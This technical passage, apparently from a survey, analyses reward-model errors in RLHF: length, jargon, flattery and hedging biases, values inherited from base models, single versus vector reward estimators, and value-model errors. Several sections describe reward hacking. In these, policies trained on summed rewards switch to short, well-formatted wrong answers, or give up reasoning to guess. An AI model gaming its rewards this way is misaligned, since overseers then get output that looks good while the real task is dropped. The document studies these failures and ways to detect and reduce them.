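| Miss | Miss | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 labelled 73 per cent of all pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so the last column describes only the other 27 per cent. In those pairs, the reward model's disagreements with the annotator are concentrated where GPT-4 also disagrees with the annotator. Revel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two models judge helpfulness and harmlessness in a similar way, which sometimes differs from the human labels.

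In a second regression, misses were more likely when the rejected answer was eloquent or harmless, when the chosen answer was sexually explicit or manipulative, and when the two answers were similar.

Most of this would happen even if the reward model matched the annotators' weights exactly. A model that rewards harmlessness will score the harmless answer higher, so its misses will be concentrated in pairs where the annotator chose the other one. Split votes add misses that no model could avoid. Resistance of 26 per cent could therefore occur even if the model made no error about preferences. A better test would take the pairs that differ in harmlessness and compare the average probability the model gives to the harmless answer with the share of annotators who chose it.

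The final step in SEAL tests *alignment robustness*. Mistral 7B, a small language model, rewrote a random 1 per cent of the pairs in a different tone while trying to keep the meaning. The researchers analysed the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The share of scores that matched the human label fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and of the features they checked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than the imprint because it was measured by changing the text.

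Another approach is to build recognisable features into the reward model. SARM and SparseRM, two designs from 2025, use a sparse autoencoder to break the language model's internal state into features and then compute the score from them. If the score is a weighted sum, we can read each feature's contribution directly. For example, one feature might contribute 0.9 to a score of 1.2 and another 0.3. This avoids the uncertainty of a regression fitted afterwards. However, each feature's name is still somebody's interpretation, and a large contribution from "formal tone" doesn't show whether the model gives formality more weight than annotators do.

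### Editing one feature at a time

A correlation between scores and a feature doesn't show that the feature caused the scores. Long answers, for example, may score well because they contain more correct information. Researchers can try to isolate a feature by having a language model rewrite an answer to change only that feature, but rewriting tends to change other things as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's scores. It should have had no effect. One misspelt review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. From that comparison, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by two points.

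The researchers' solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. When asked to restore the opening vowel, GPT-4o began the text with "It" again but kept the corrected spelling. This version also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites' scores is zero, which is the right answer. Across the whole dataset, estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while estimates from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

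The method relies on two conditions: rewriting must make the same unwanted changes in both directions, and those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If GPT-4o adds facts when it lengthens an answer but doesn't remove them when it shortens one, the estimate for length will be too high. Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. They suggest much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of such comparisons.

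*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people. The researchers used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork dataset, scored the pairs. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

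The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent, so the reward models didn't favour it overall, but they scored it lower much less often than people rejected it. These gaps are errors about preferences, at least those of the people in the study.

For list formatting, by contrast, reward models and people chose the formatted version equally often and disagreed on only 12.6 per cent of pairs. A developer who dislikes bulleted lists is therefore disagreeing with people's taste, which the models matched closely. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots used as judges chose them about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent for people.

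Reward models and people can prefer a feature at equal rates and still disagree about individual answers. The reward models contradicted the human majority in 40.6 per cent of pairs on flattery and in more than half on jargon. Two judges choosing independently at the jargon preference rates of 47.5 and 20.9 per cent would disagree on about 49 per cent of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people on jargon no more often than they would have by chance.

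The training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one answer had any. Jargon probably goes along with expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model can't separate the two if they usually occur together. An edit that adds jargon without expertise does separate them. If so, the model's fit to its labels was reasonable, but it rewarded jargon rather than expertise.

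Different people judged the edited pairs and labelled Skywork, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in taste. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Some of the edits changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise also gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol.

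Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had been made longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, closing more than half the gap to the human rate, but their disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.6 points. Evidently a model's average preference for length can move closer to people's without the model getting much better at judging which particular answers are too long.

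Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise and one padded to nearly three times the length. An older OpenAssistant model could barely tell the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several recent models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

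The same five models penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Between two wrong answers, all five scored the confident one higher. These tests measure reward errors against correctness, so they don't show that the models mispredicted their annotators' preferences. HH-RLHF's annotators also marked down uncertainty, and the models could have learned that preference correctly.

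To remove it, Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over hedged answers, subtracted the average over unhedged ones, and scaled the result to a vector p of length one. They then replaced each answer's internal state h with

h − (p · h) p

which deletes the part of h that lies along p. Afterwards the models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. Since deleting one direction changed the scores this way, the model's treatment of hedging must run largely through it. The same operation reduced biases for length and for the position of an answer, but flattery and a taste for the style of particular language models largely resisted it.

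An edit can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five features chosen in advance, including exclamation marks and bold text. The list of known features keeps growing, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on reward models that favour redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to combine open-ended search with editing. It generated candidate explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs and filtered them with counterfactual edits, leaving six suspected biases. Training on edited pairs that targeted such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Like SEAL's imprints, these explanations describe the model, and people would have to judge the same edits to show whether the six biases are errors about preferences.

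### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained model it is built on, not from annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In models built on Google's Gemma, an average of five of the ten top-scoring words were about relationships, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none were about individual achievement. In models built on Meta's Llama, fewer of the top-scoring words were about relationships and some were about achievement, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity". Over 54 versions of the question, the difference between the two families was medium-sized by statistical convention.

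These models came from different developers with different data, so the researchers also trained their own, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, using the same 77,000 comparisons and identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. Annotators can't be the source of the difference, because both models were trained on the same labels. At least one of the two models, and perhaps both, scored responses partly by values that didn't come from the comparisons.

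The original language models show the same pattern before any preference training. Llama gives relatively more probability to words about achievement, and Gemma to words about relationships. Presumably few annotators were asked to choose between "Love" and "Freedom". This probably helps the initial leaning survive, since a reward model can fit its labels well without losing it.

Training on more comparisons helps narrow the gap. With another dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma had largely disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, but in a smaller experiment with Qwen, a third family of models, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained at that point. Two reward models from another team still had a striking gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the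 base model's values too.

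## Single-feature, single-score and vector estimators compared

A reward model can overrate long answers because it has no feature for accuracy, in which case it needs one. It can also overrate them because accuracy and length went together so often in its training data that its errors never distinguished the two, in which case it needs training examples that produce more informative errors. Writers often confuse these problems by calling reward models "one-dimensional", which could refer to the features that go into a score or to the single number that comes out.

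The estimators in this section differ in how many features they can weigh and how many errors they receive for each answer or comparison.

| Estimator | Features it can weigh | Errors per answer or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | One | One |
| Single-score | Many | One |
| Vector | Many | One for each score |

Ordinary reward models are single-score estimators. They may compute thousands of features, but each comparison gives them one preference residual.

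### One feature

Suppose that an answer's true value is its accuracy and nothing else, and that people rate this value exactly. The estimator gets the ratings as labels but has only length as an input. We measure accuracy a and length ℓ as deviations from their averages, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The estimator predicts wℓ, and training minimises the average squared difference between rating and prediction:

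average of (a − wℓ)² = 1 − w + w²

The minimum is at w = 0.5. Length has no effect on value, but it gets a positive weight because it correlates with accuracy.

The residual is now a − 0.5ℓ. Its covariance with length is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its covariance with accuracy is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and its variance is also 0.75, so its correlation with accuracy is 0.75/√0.75 = 0.87. An analyst who measured accuracy separately would soon find that the estimator omits it, but the estimator can't use this information because it has no weight on accuracy to correct.

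Since the ratings are exact, the residual here is the reward error with its sign reversed. On answers like those in the training data, the estimator is crude but useful, accounting for a quarter of the variance in value. But suppose a policy learns to make its answers 4 units longer without making them more accurate. The predicted value rises by 2 and the real value stays the same, so the reward error rises by 2. The estimator relies on the correlation of 0.5 between accuracy and length in the old answers, and the policy has changed that correlation.

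Fresh ratings would help a little. If the policy pads a random half of its answers by 4 units, the variance of length rises from 1 to 5, while its covariance with accuracy stays at 0.5. The best weight on length then falls to 0.1 (if the estimator can also adjust a constant), and padding raises an answer's predicted value by only 0.4 points. But length then accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance in value, so the estimator is harder to exploit mainly because it predicts little.

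### One score from many features

An estimator can also use both features, accuracy and length, and learn their weights from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1. In the first pair, the preferred answer leads by 1 in accuracy and by 2 in length. With zero weights, the predicted probability p that the preferred answer wins is 0.5, so the preference residual is also 0.5. Each weight changes by the residual times the feature difference, so the update is (0.5, 1.0). Length accounts for two-thirds of the total weight change only because the answers differed more in length.

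In a second pair, an accurate answer beats a wrong one that is 2 units longer. The score difference is 0.5 × 1 − 1.0 × 2 = −1.5, so p is 0.18 and the residual is 0.82. The update is (0.82, −1.64), and the weights become (1.32, −0.64).

The weight on length has overshot zero and is now negative. Going through the same two pairs again moves the weights to (1.81, 0.34) and then to (2.05, −0.15). The weight on accuracy keeps growing, while the weight on length swings around zero by smaller amounts, as we would expect if the annotators care only about accuracy.

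Both residuals were needed to identify the feature with the wrong weight, because the accurate answer was longer in one pair and shorter in the other. More copies of the first pair would only have increased both weights in the same proportion. In general, separating K weights requires comparisons whose feature differences point in K independent directions.

Developers can also design a single-score estimator to ignore most of its features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

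r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where θⱼ is the strength of factor j in the answer and Φⱼ is that factor's weight for all answers. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each, and training penalises departures from a prior distribution that encourages most values to be close to zero. The hope is that the factors that survive are the ones that predict preferences across the whole dataset, while quirks of particular examples drop out. All the factors share one preference residual, because the Bradley-Terry formula still uses only r₁ − r₂.

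In the hard part of RM-Bench, a public test, the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. An ordinary reward model's scores on it had a correlation of 0.488 with length, compared with 0.123 for the sparse model's. In another test set, about a quarter of the pairs contained factors whose strengths alone would have favoured the wrong answer, but the sparse model gave those factors weights close to zero. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the sparse model was as accurate on one benchmark as the ordinary model was after 20,000.

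The drop in correlation is hard to interpret precisely because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, and comparisons don't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. Part of the drop could therefore come from changes that don't affect the choice between a long answer and a short one. Under this design, no factor can subtract from the score, so a fault such as rudeness can lower it only by weakening the factors that add to it.

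Duan and colleagues also trained a policy on the sparse model's scores. Two experts compared its answers with the original policy's on 50 prompts. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answers 51 per cent of the time and the original's 31 per cent. The experts didn't judge a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, so training on one might have produced a similar improvement.

### Whether one score controls only one direction

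Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that a single score is too narrow to control many kinds of quality. They describe an answer by N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K, and treat the policy as an agent that divides a limited amount of effort among them. The agent's weight on quality i is

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation doesn't cover it

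Here wᵢ is the true weight of quality i, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that when K is smaller than N, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than it should, and usually puts in less.

Wang and Huang argue that a reward model with one output gives the policy one dimension of feedback (K = 1), no matter how complex the model is inside or how many qualities of the answer it judges. They say the policy can improve only along the gradient of the score, and that the score does not control any direction at right angles to that gradient.

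If a score gives a weight of 0.9 to each unit of accuracy and 0.1 to each hundred words, an answer that loses one unit of accuracy and gains 900 words keeps the same score, so training on that score does nothing to prevent the exchange. At any given answer, the score has only one direction of steepest increase.

But that direction can include every feature, so the score falls if accuracy alone falls or if length alone falls. The only changes it leaves uncontrolled are those in which a gain on one feature exactly offsets a loss on another. If the score's weights match people's own, people are indifferent to those changes.

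Wang and Huang's model can be used to check whether the damage comes from using a single score or from leaving out a quality. Suppose two qualities have true weights of 2 and 1, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The best division of effort is then 0.8 and 0.2. If the evaluation combines both qualities into one score with the true weights, an agent that maximises the score chooses this division. If the evaluation leaves out the second quality and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights become 2 and 0.5, and effort on the second quality drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. The agent maximises a single score in both cases, so the damage must come from the missing quality.

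The paper's method for predicting which qualities a policy will exaggerate also conflicts with setting K = 1. The method is to compute how a reward model's score changes with each quality and compare the result with the true weight. A quality whose weight in the score is too high should attract too much effort, as flattery does if raters confuse pleasant answers with correct ones. The method is sensible, but it assumes that one score can have a separate weight for each quality.

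The direction of steepest increase can also vary between answers. Suppose the score is accuracy times clarity, each between 0 and 1. An answer with accuracy 0.9 and clarity 0.2 gains most from becoming clearer, while one with accuracy 0.2 and clarity 0.9 gains most from becoming more accurate. Training a policy on both answers therefore rewards improvement in both features. The paper's information-theoretic argument is about the limit on what one score can reveal about one answer, but training uses many answers. If the score is a weighted sum of N features, the scores of N sufficiently different answers determine all the weights.

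So the claim fails as a general rule about single scores, but it holds for any quality that doesn't affect the score and isn't linked to one that does. However many answers are used, they create no pressure to improve such a quality. Learning from one number per answer may also take more answers than learning from several numbers per answer. The theory doesn't measure this difference, and Wang and Huang don't test it in experiments.

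The claim matters to their larger argument about AI agents that use tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds a quality to check, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. Developers' spending on evaluation is unlikely to grow that fast, so if each quality needs a separate check, the share covered should shrink towards zero. A reward model that judges the whole result might respond to combinations that nobody listed, although the theory doesn't establish how reliably.

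### Separate labels for separate attributes

The most direct way to check each of a vector estimator's scores is to compare it with ratings from people who judged each attribute separately. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of such ratings, covering attributes like helpfulness, correctness and coherence. ArmoRM is a reward model that scores each answer on several attributes.

Suppose a model of this kind predicts 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, on a scale from 0 to 4, and a rater gives 1 and 4. The errors are −2 and 0. A single-score estimator that predicted the average would have expected 3.5 and received 2.5, an error of −1. It would have had the same error if the rater had given 3 and 2. The separate errors distinguish a factual mistake that the estimator overlooked from a muddled answer that it took for a clear one, and training can then correct one score without disturbing the other. (Some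 neuroscientists have proposed that dopamine neurons carry feature-specific errors of this sort.)

The error in predicting a correctness rating doesn't measure how much the rater cares about correctness. Someone may rate an answer 1 for correctness and still prefer it because it is kind or easy to follow. To learn how people weigh one attribute against another, developers need overall preferences. Each overall comparison again gives only one preference residual for all the weights. If developers choose the weights themselves, the combined score reflects their priorities rather than the annotators'.

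Separate ratings also take more work, since five attributes require five judgements of every answer. Someone has to choose the attributes, and if they leave one out, a correlated feature can take over its weight, as happened to accuracy in the single-feature example.

The ratings may also overlap so much that the extra scores add little. A rater who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. If two scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of only 0.2. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used ArmoRM to score answers to HelpSteer2's prompts and found that its scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose and fell together.

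### Dimensions found without attribute labels

Researchers can also try to extract several dimensions from ordinary comparisons, for example with principal component analysis. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's internal features from the chosen answer's. The analysis finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate score.

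These are directions in which answers differ, and people may not care about all of them. If the analyst doesn't subtract the average difference first, the labels don't influence the directions, because switching the chosen and rejected answers reverses a difference without changing its size. The labels are then useful only for deciding how much weight each direction should get.

Another method uses annotators' identities, as Movva and colleagues did when they fitted personal weights for bulleted lists. Each comparison still has only one residual, but it adjusts the weights of the person who made the choice, so the fitted weights show which features matter more to some people than to others.

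Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward model that learns its dimensions during training, the General Preference Model (GPM). It represents each answer by a point on each of k planes. If answers i and j have the coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) on a plane, i's score against j on that plane is

s = yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of each plane's score. The model multiplies each score by a weight that depends on the prompt, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ.

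A vector estimator can represent preferences that go in a circle. If answers A, B and C lie on a plane at distance 1 from the centre and 120 degrees apart, then with a weight of 1, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each with a probability of 0.70. One score per answer can't represent this, because under the Bradley-Terry formula A must usually beat C if A usually beats B and B usually beats C.

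Umer and colleagues report that when they trained with three planes on the Skywork dataset, the planes roughly corresponded to helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

GPM has several scores but only one error per comparison, because the annotator makes a single choice. The correction to each plane's score is the same preference residual multiplied by that plane's weight. While it learns from comparisons, GPM is therefore closer to a single-score estimator than to a vector estimator with separate labels. Its separate scores make a difference later, when developers use them to train the policy.

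### What is lost when scores are summed

Training the policy requires one advantage for each answer or token, so developers usually add the separate scores together. Adding them can do harm even if every score is correct.

Yuan and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with three rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for keeping to a length limit. With equal weights, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can get the same total. In one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 0 for accuracy, 1 for format and 1 for length. The researchers call this "aggregation-induced reward hacking".

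It may be hard for such a policy to recover. The training used GRPO with groups of eight answers to the same problem. If every problem were equally hard, the chance that all eight answers are wrong would be 9 per cent at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47 per cent at 0.090. When all eight are wrong, each gets an accuracy reward of zero, so that reward doesn't affect which answers become more likely.

After this training with fixed weights, the average accuracy of the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, even though accuracy was one of the rewards. Yuan and colleagues then changed the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward if it lagged behind the others, fluctuated or stopped improving. Accuracy rose to 60.7 per cent, but average compliance with the format was 70.2 per cent, compared with 94.4 under fixed weights. The plain average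 of the accuracy, format and length scores was also lower with changing weights, at 66.8 against 75.4. The fixed weights therefore did badly only if accuracy matters most, as almost anyone would say it does in mathematics.

The failure doesn't always occur. Fixed equal weights raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same summed reward with PPO instead of GRPO left its accuracy at 54.3 per cent, close to where it started. On open-ended prompts, where ArmoRM's three scores were highly correlated, changing the weights raised their average only from 78.9 to 79.5. That result provides no evidence about reward error, because ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

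Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, work out when summing favours the wrong behaviour. In their model there are two yes/no rewards, say for correctness and brevity, and the policy chooses between two useful behaviours (a third earns nothing):

- *Guessing* always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability η.
- *Reasoning* earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it misses the brevity reward and is correct with probability ρ.

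On average, guessing earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more total reward than reasoning. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing earns 1.10 and reasoning 1.01. A policy that switches from reasoning to guessing therefore gains 0.09 in reward, while its accuracy falls from 91 to 10 per cent.

The paper proves that GRPO converges to guessing from any starting point if η and ρ are both below 1. This holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike, scores one success higher than none, and never scores two successes lower than one. The proof follows GRPO's average updates, ignoring the randomness of individual groups, and assumes that guessing always earns the easy reward.

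Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on the ground-truth reward. If correctness has a true weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, guessing earns a true reward of 0.19 and reasoning 0.83, so learning to guess has made the policy much worse. If people value both equally, guessing is the better behaviour and the summed reward has no error.

Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

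| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share of answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Each reward normalised, then summed | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Credit only if both succeed | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

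The four policies with a pass@4 near 0.22 had stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a guessed answer. A smaller weight on brevity didn't prevent this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four answers in a group are wrong and two are short, a brevity weight of 0.5 gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A weight of 0.1 gives the same advantages.

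The last rule in the table, trust-anchored gating, gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. Wrong answers gain nothing from being short. Long correct answers still earn something, which they don't under the rule that requires both correctness and brevity, so the policy is still rewarded for working problems out.

A program checked each answer and counted its tokens, so these two rewards had no errors. The policy failed because success on one reward could offset failure on the other in the sum. Li and colleagues set the brevity limit well below the length the model used when rewarded only for correctness, so ordinary combinations of rewards may conflict less. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also worked in another of their tests with the same model, which added a reward for negative final answers. Pass@4 was 0.616 with those weights and 0.041 with equal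 weights.

Gating requires choosing which reward comes first. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and chose the reward that moved the model least from its starting point. They reasoned that an exploitable reward tends to pull the policy into behaviour it almost never showed before. This method chose correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a reward that causes little movement needn't match what people value.

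### Keeping the scores apart while training the policy

Tracking separate scores can reveal problems even if training uses only one of them. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator to score well on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while the scores from two models of human preference had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. The average change would have hidden these falls, because a fourth model's score rose by 6.2 per cent. That model predicted human choices almost as well as the better of the two whose scores fell (87.6 against 88.5 per cent), so the separate scores revealed a conflict but not which score to trust.

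Umer and colleagues put GPM's planes on the same scale before combining their scores. Their method samples eight answers to a prompt and, on each plane, averages an answer's scores against the other seven. It then subtracts the group's mean for that plane and divides by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it multiplies each result by the plane's weight and adds them up to get the answer's advantage. Standard GRPO normalises the total instead, so one feature with widely spread scores can determine nearly all the advantages.

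The paper's proposition about resistance to reward hacking compares a balanced answer with a one-sided answer that is better on one plane and worse on all the others. The one-sided answer gets the lower advantage if its weighted losses add up to more than its weighted gain. For example, with three planes weighted 1 each, a gain of 1.5 on verbosity and a loss of 1 on each of the other two lower the total by 0.5, so the policy becomes less likely to give the one-sided answer than the balanced one. If the losses are only 0.5 each, the total rises by 0.5 and the one-sided answer gets the higher advantage.

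The proposition follows almost directly from its condition by simple arithmetic. Umer and colleagues contrast it with a scalar reward, under which the one-sided answer "always wins", but they assume that the scalar reward already gives that answer the higher score. A single score that put enough weight on the losses would rule out that answer too. The proposition therefore doesn't show that vector estimators resist reward hacking while single-score estimators don't.

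Normalisation may make the condition easier to meet, because no answer in a group of eight can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean on any plane, but it doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. If all eight answers are equally inaccurate, the method sets their accuracy advantages to zero, so it doesn't penalise the inaccuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment, normalising correctness and brevity separately worked no better than adding them directly. The experiment used yes/no rewards rather than learned planes, so it doesn't test GPM itself, but it shows that a common scale isn't enough. Normalisation also magnifies meaningless differences on a plane where all the answers are about equally good.

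A second safeguard monitors each plane's share of the variation between answers. Suppose the shares are one-third each at the start and later become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares is 0.46. When the divergence exceeds 0.2, the method lowers the weight of the plane whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy. This should catch a policy that produces verbose answers alongside normal ones. It could miss a policy that pads all its answers equally, because equal padding doesn't add to the variation between them.

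Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method with three planes reached a win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, reached 41.9 per cent. The new method reached 44.2 per cent with one plane, 51.9 per cent with two and 55.7 per cent with six.

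The gain of about 12 points from one plane to three could arise because a reward model with more planes can fit the annotators' choices more closely, or because the policy's training can treat the planes separately. Another test by Umer and colleagues helps to distinguish these causes. When they kept three planes but normalised them all with one shared mean and standard deviation, the win rate fell by about 4 points, to 52.3 per cent, and the answers became almost a third longer. Switching off the monitoring lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and by 8.7 after five. GPT-4 Turbo judged all these comparisons, so some of the improvement might not appear if people judged them instead.

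## What the value model's errors add

Vector estimators can produce a separate error for each feature of an answer, whereas the value model produces one for each token. Every time the policy adds a token, the value model predicts the finished answer's score again. The resulting temporal-difference errors can show where in an answer the expected score rose or fell, which a single preference residual for the whole answer can't.

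### One error per token

The temporal-difference error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written before step t, V is the value model's prediction and rₜ is any reward received at that step. The discount factor γ can make distant rewards count for less, but developers of language models usually set it to 1. In the usual set-up, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes, the reward model's score arrives at the last token and the reward at every earlier token is zero. Once the answer is complete, no reward remains to predict, so V is 0.

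Take an answer of three tokens with a final score of 1.0, and ignore the KL penalty.

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction after it | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

The errors add up to 0.8, the score minus the first prediction. The sum always equals this difference when γ is 1, because every later prediction is added once and subtracted once. If the value model had predicted 0.9 instead of 0.5 after the first token, the errors would have been +0.7, −0.5 and +0.6, which also add up to 0.8. The later predictions only determine how the 0.8 is divided among the tokens.

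PPO turns these errors into advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With γ = 1, the advantage of a token is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. The three tokens above would get these advantages:

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.95 | +0.75 | +0.47 | +0.60 |
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.60 |

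At λ = 0, each token's advantage is only its own error. At λ = 1, it is the final score minus the prediction made just before that token. The expected score fell at the second token, but with λ at the common setting of 0.95, the token still gets a positive advantage because the answer ended up scoring well.

A low λ makes the advantages depend heavily on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong. A high λ makes them depend on the final score, which varies with everything the policy happened to write afterwards. To see what a wrong prediction does, let εₜ be the amount by which the value model overestimates the true expected score before token t. Putting this into the GAE formula changes the advantage by

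−εₜ + (1 − λ)(εₜ₊₁ + λεₜ₊₂ + λ²εₜ₊₃ + …)

At λ = 1, the only error left is −εₜ. It doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses next, so it makes the updates noisier without biasing their average. At lower values of λ, the value model's errors at later tokens also enter, and they can bias the average.

### What the errors can locate

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a problem about curves with parallel tangents. The paper's value model estimated the policy's chance of success at 0.6 after a correct opening. The policy then wrongly rejected a valid solution, and the estimate dropped to 0.1. The temporal-difference error of −0.5 points to the faulty step.

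The location of an error is harder to interpret when the reward model is learned. Suppose the value model's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 over a sentence that gives the right name in a confident tone. The reward model may score accuracy, confidence or both. The value model outputs only one score at each position, so the error of +0.3 shows where the prediction rose but not which feature raised it. A researcher would have to edit the sentence to find out more.

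A temporal-difference error isn't necessarily a mistake by the value model either. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens next, and the answers that follow score 0.8 and 0.2 on average. The correct prediction before the token is written is 0.5, so the error is +0.3 or −0.3, depending on which token the policy writes. Even a perfect value model can therefore have nonzero errors, though they average zero at every step.

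The correct value prediction also depends on the policy. A half-finished proof has a higher value if the policy is more likely to complete it. This may be why GPT-5 did poorly when Shan and colleagues asked it to estimate another model's chance of success from partial solutions. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the other model's size and average success rate. A much smaller model, trained on the other model's actual results and given the same information, had an error of 0.051.

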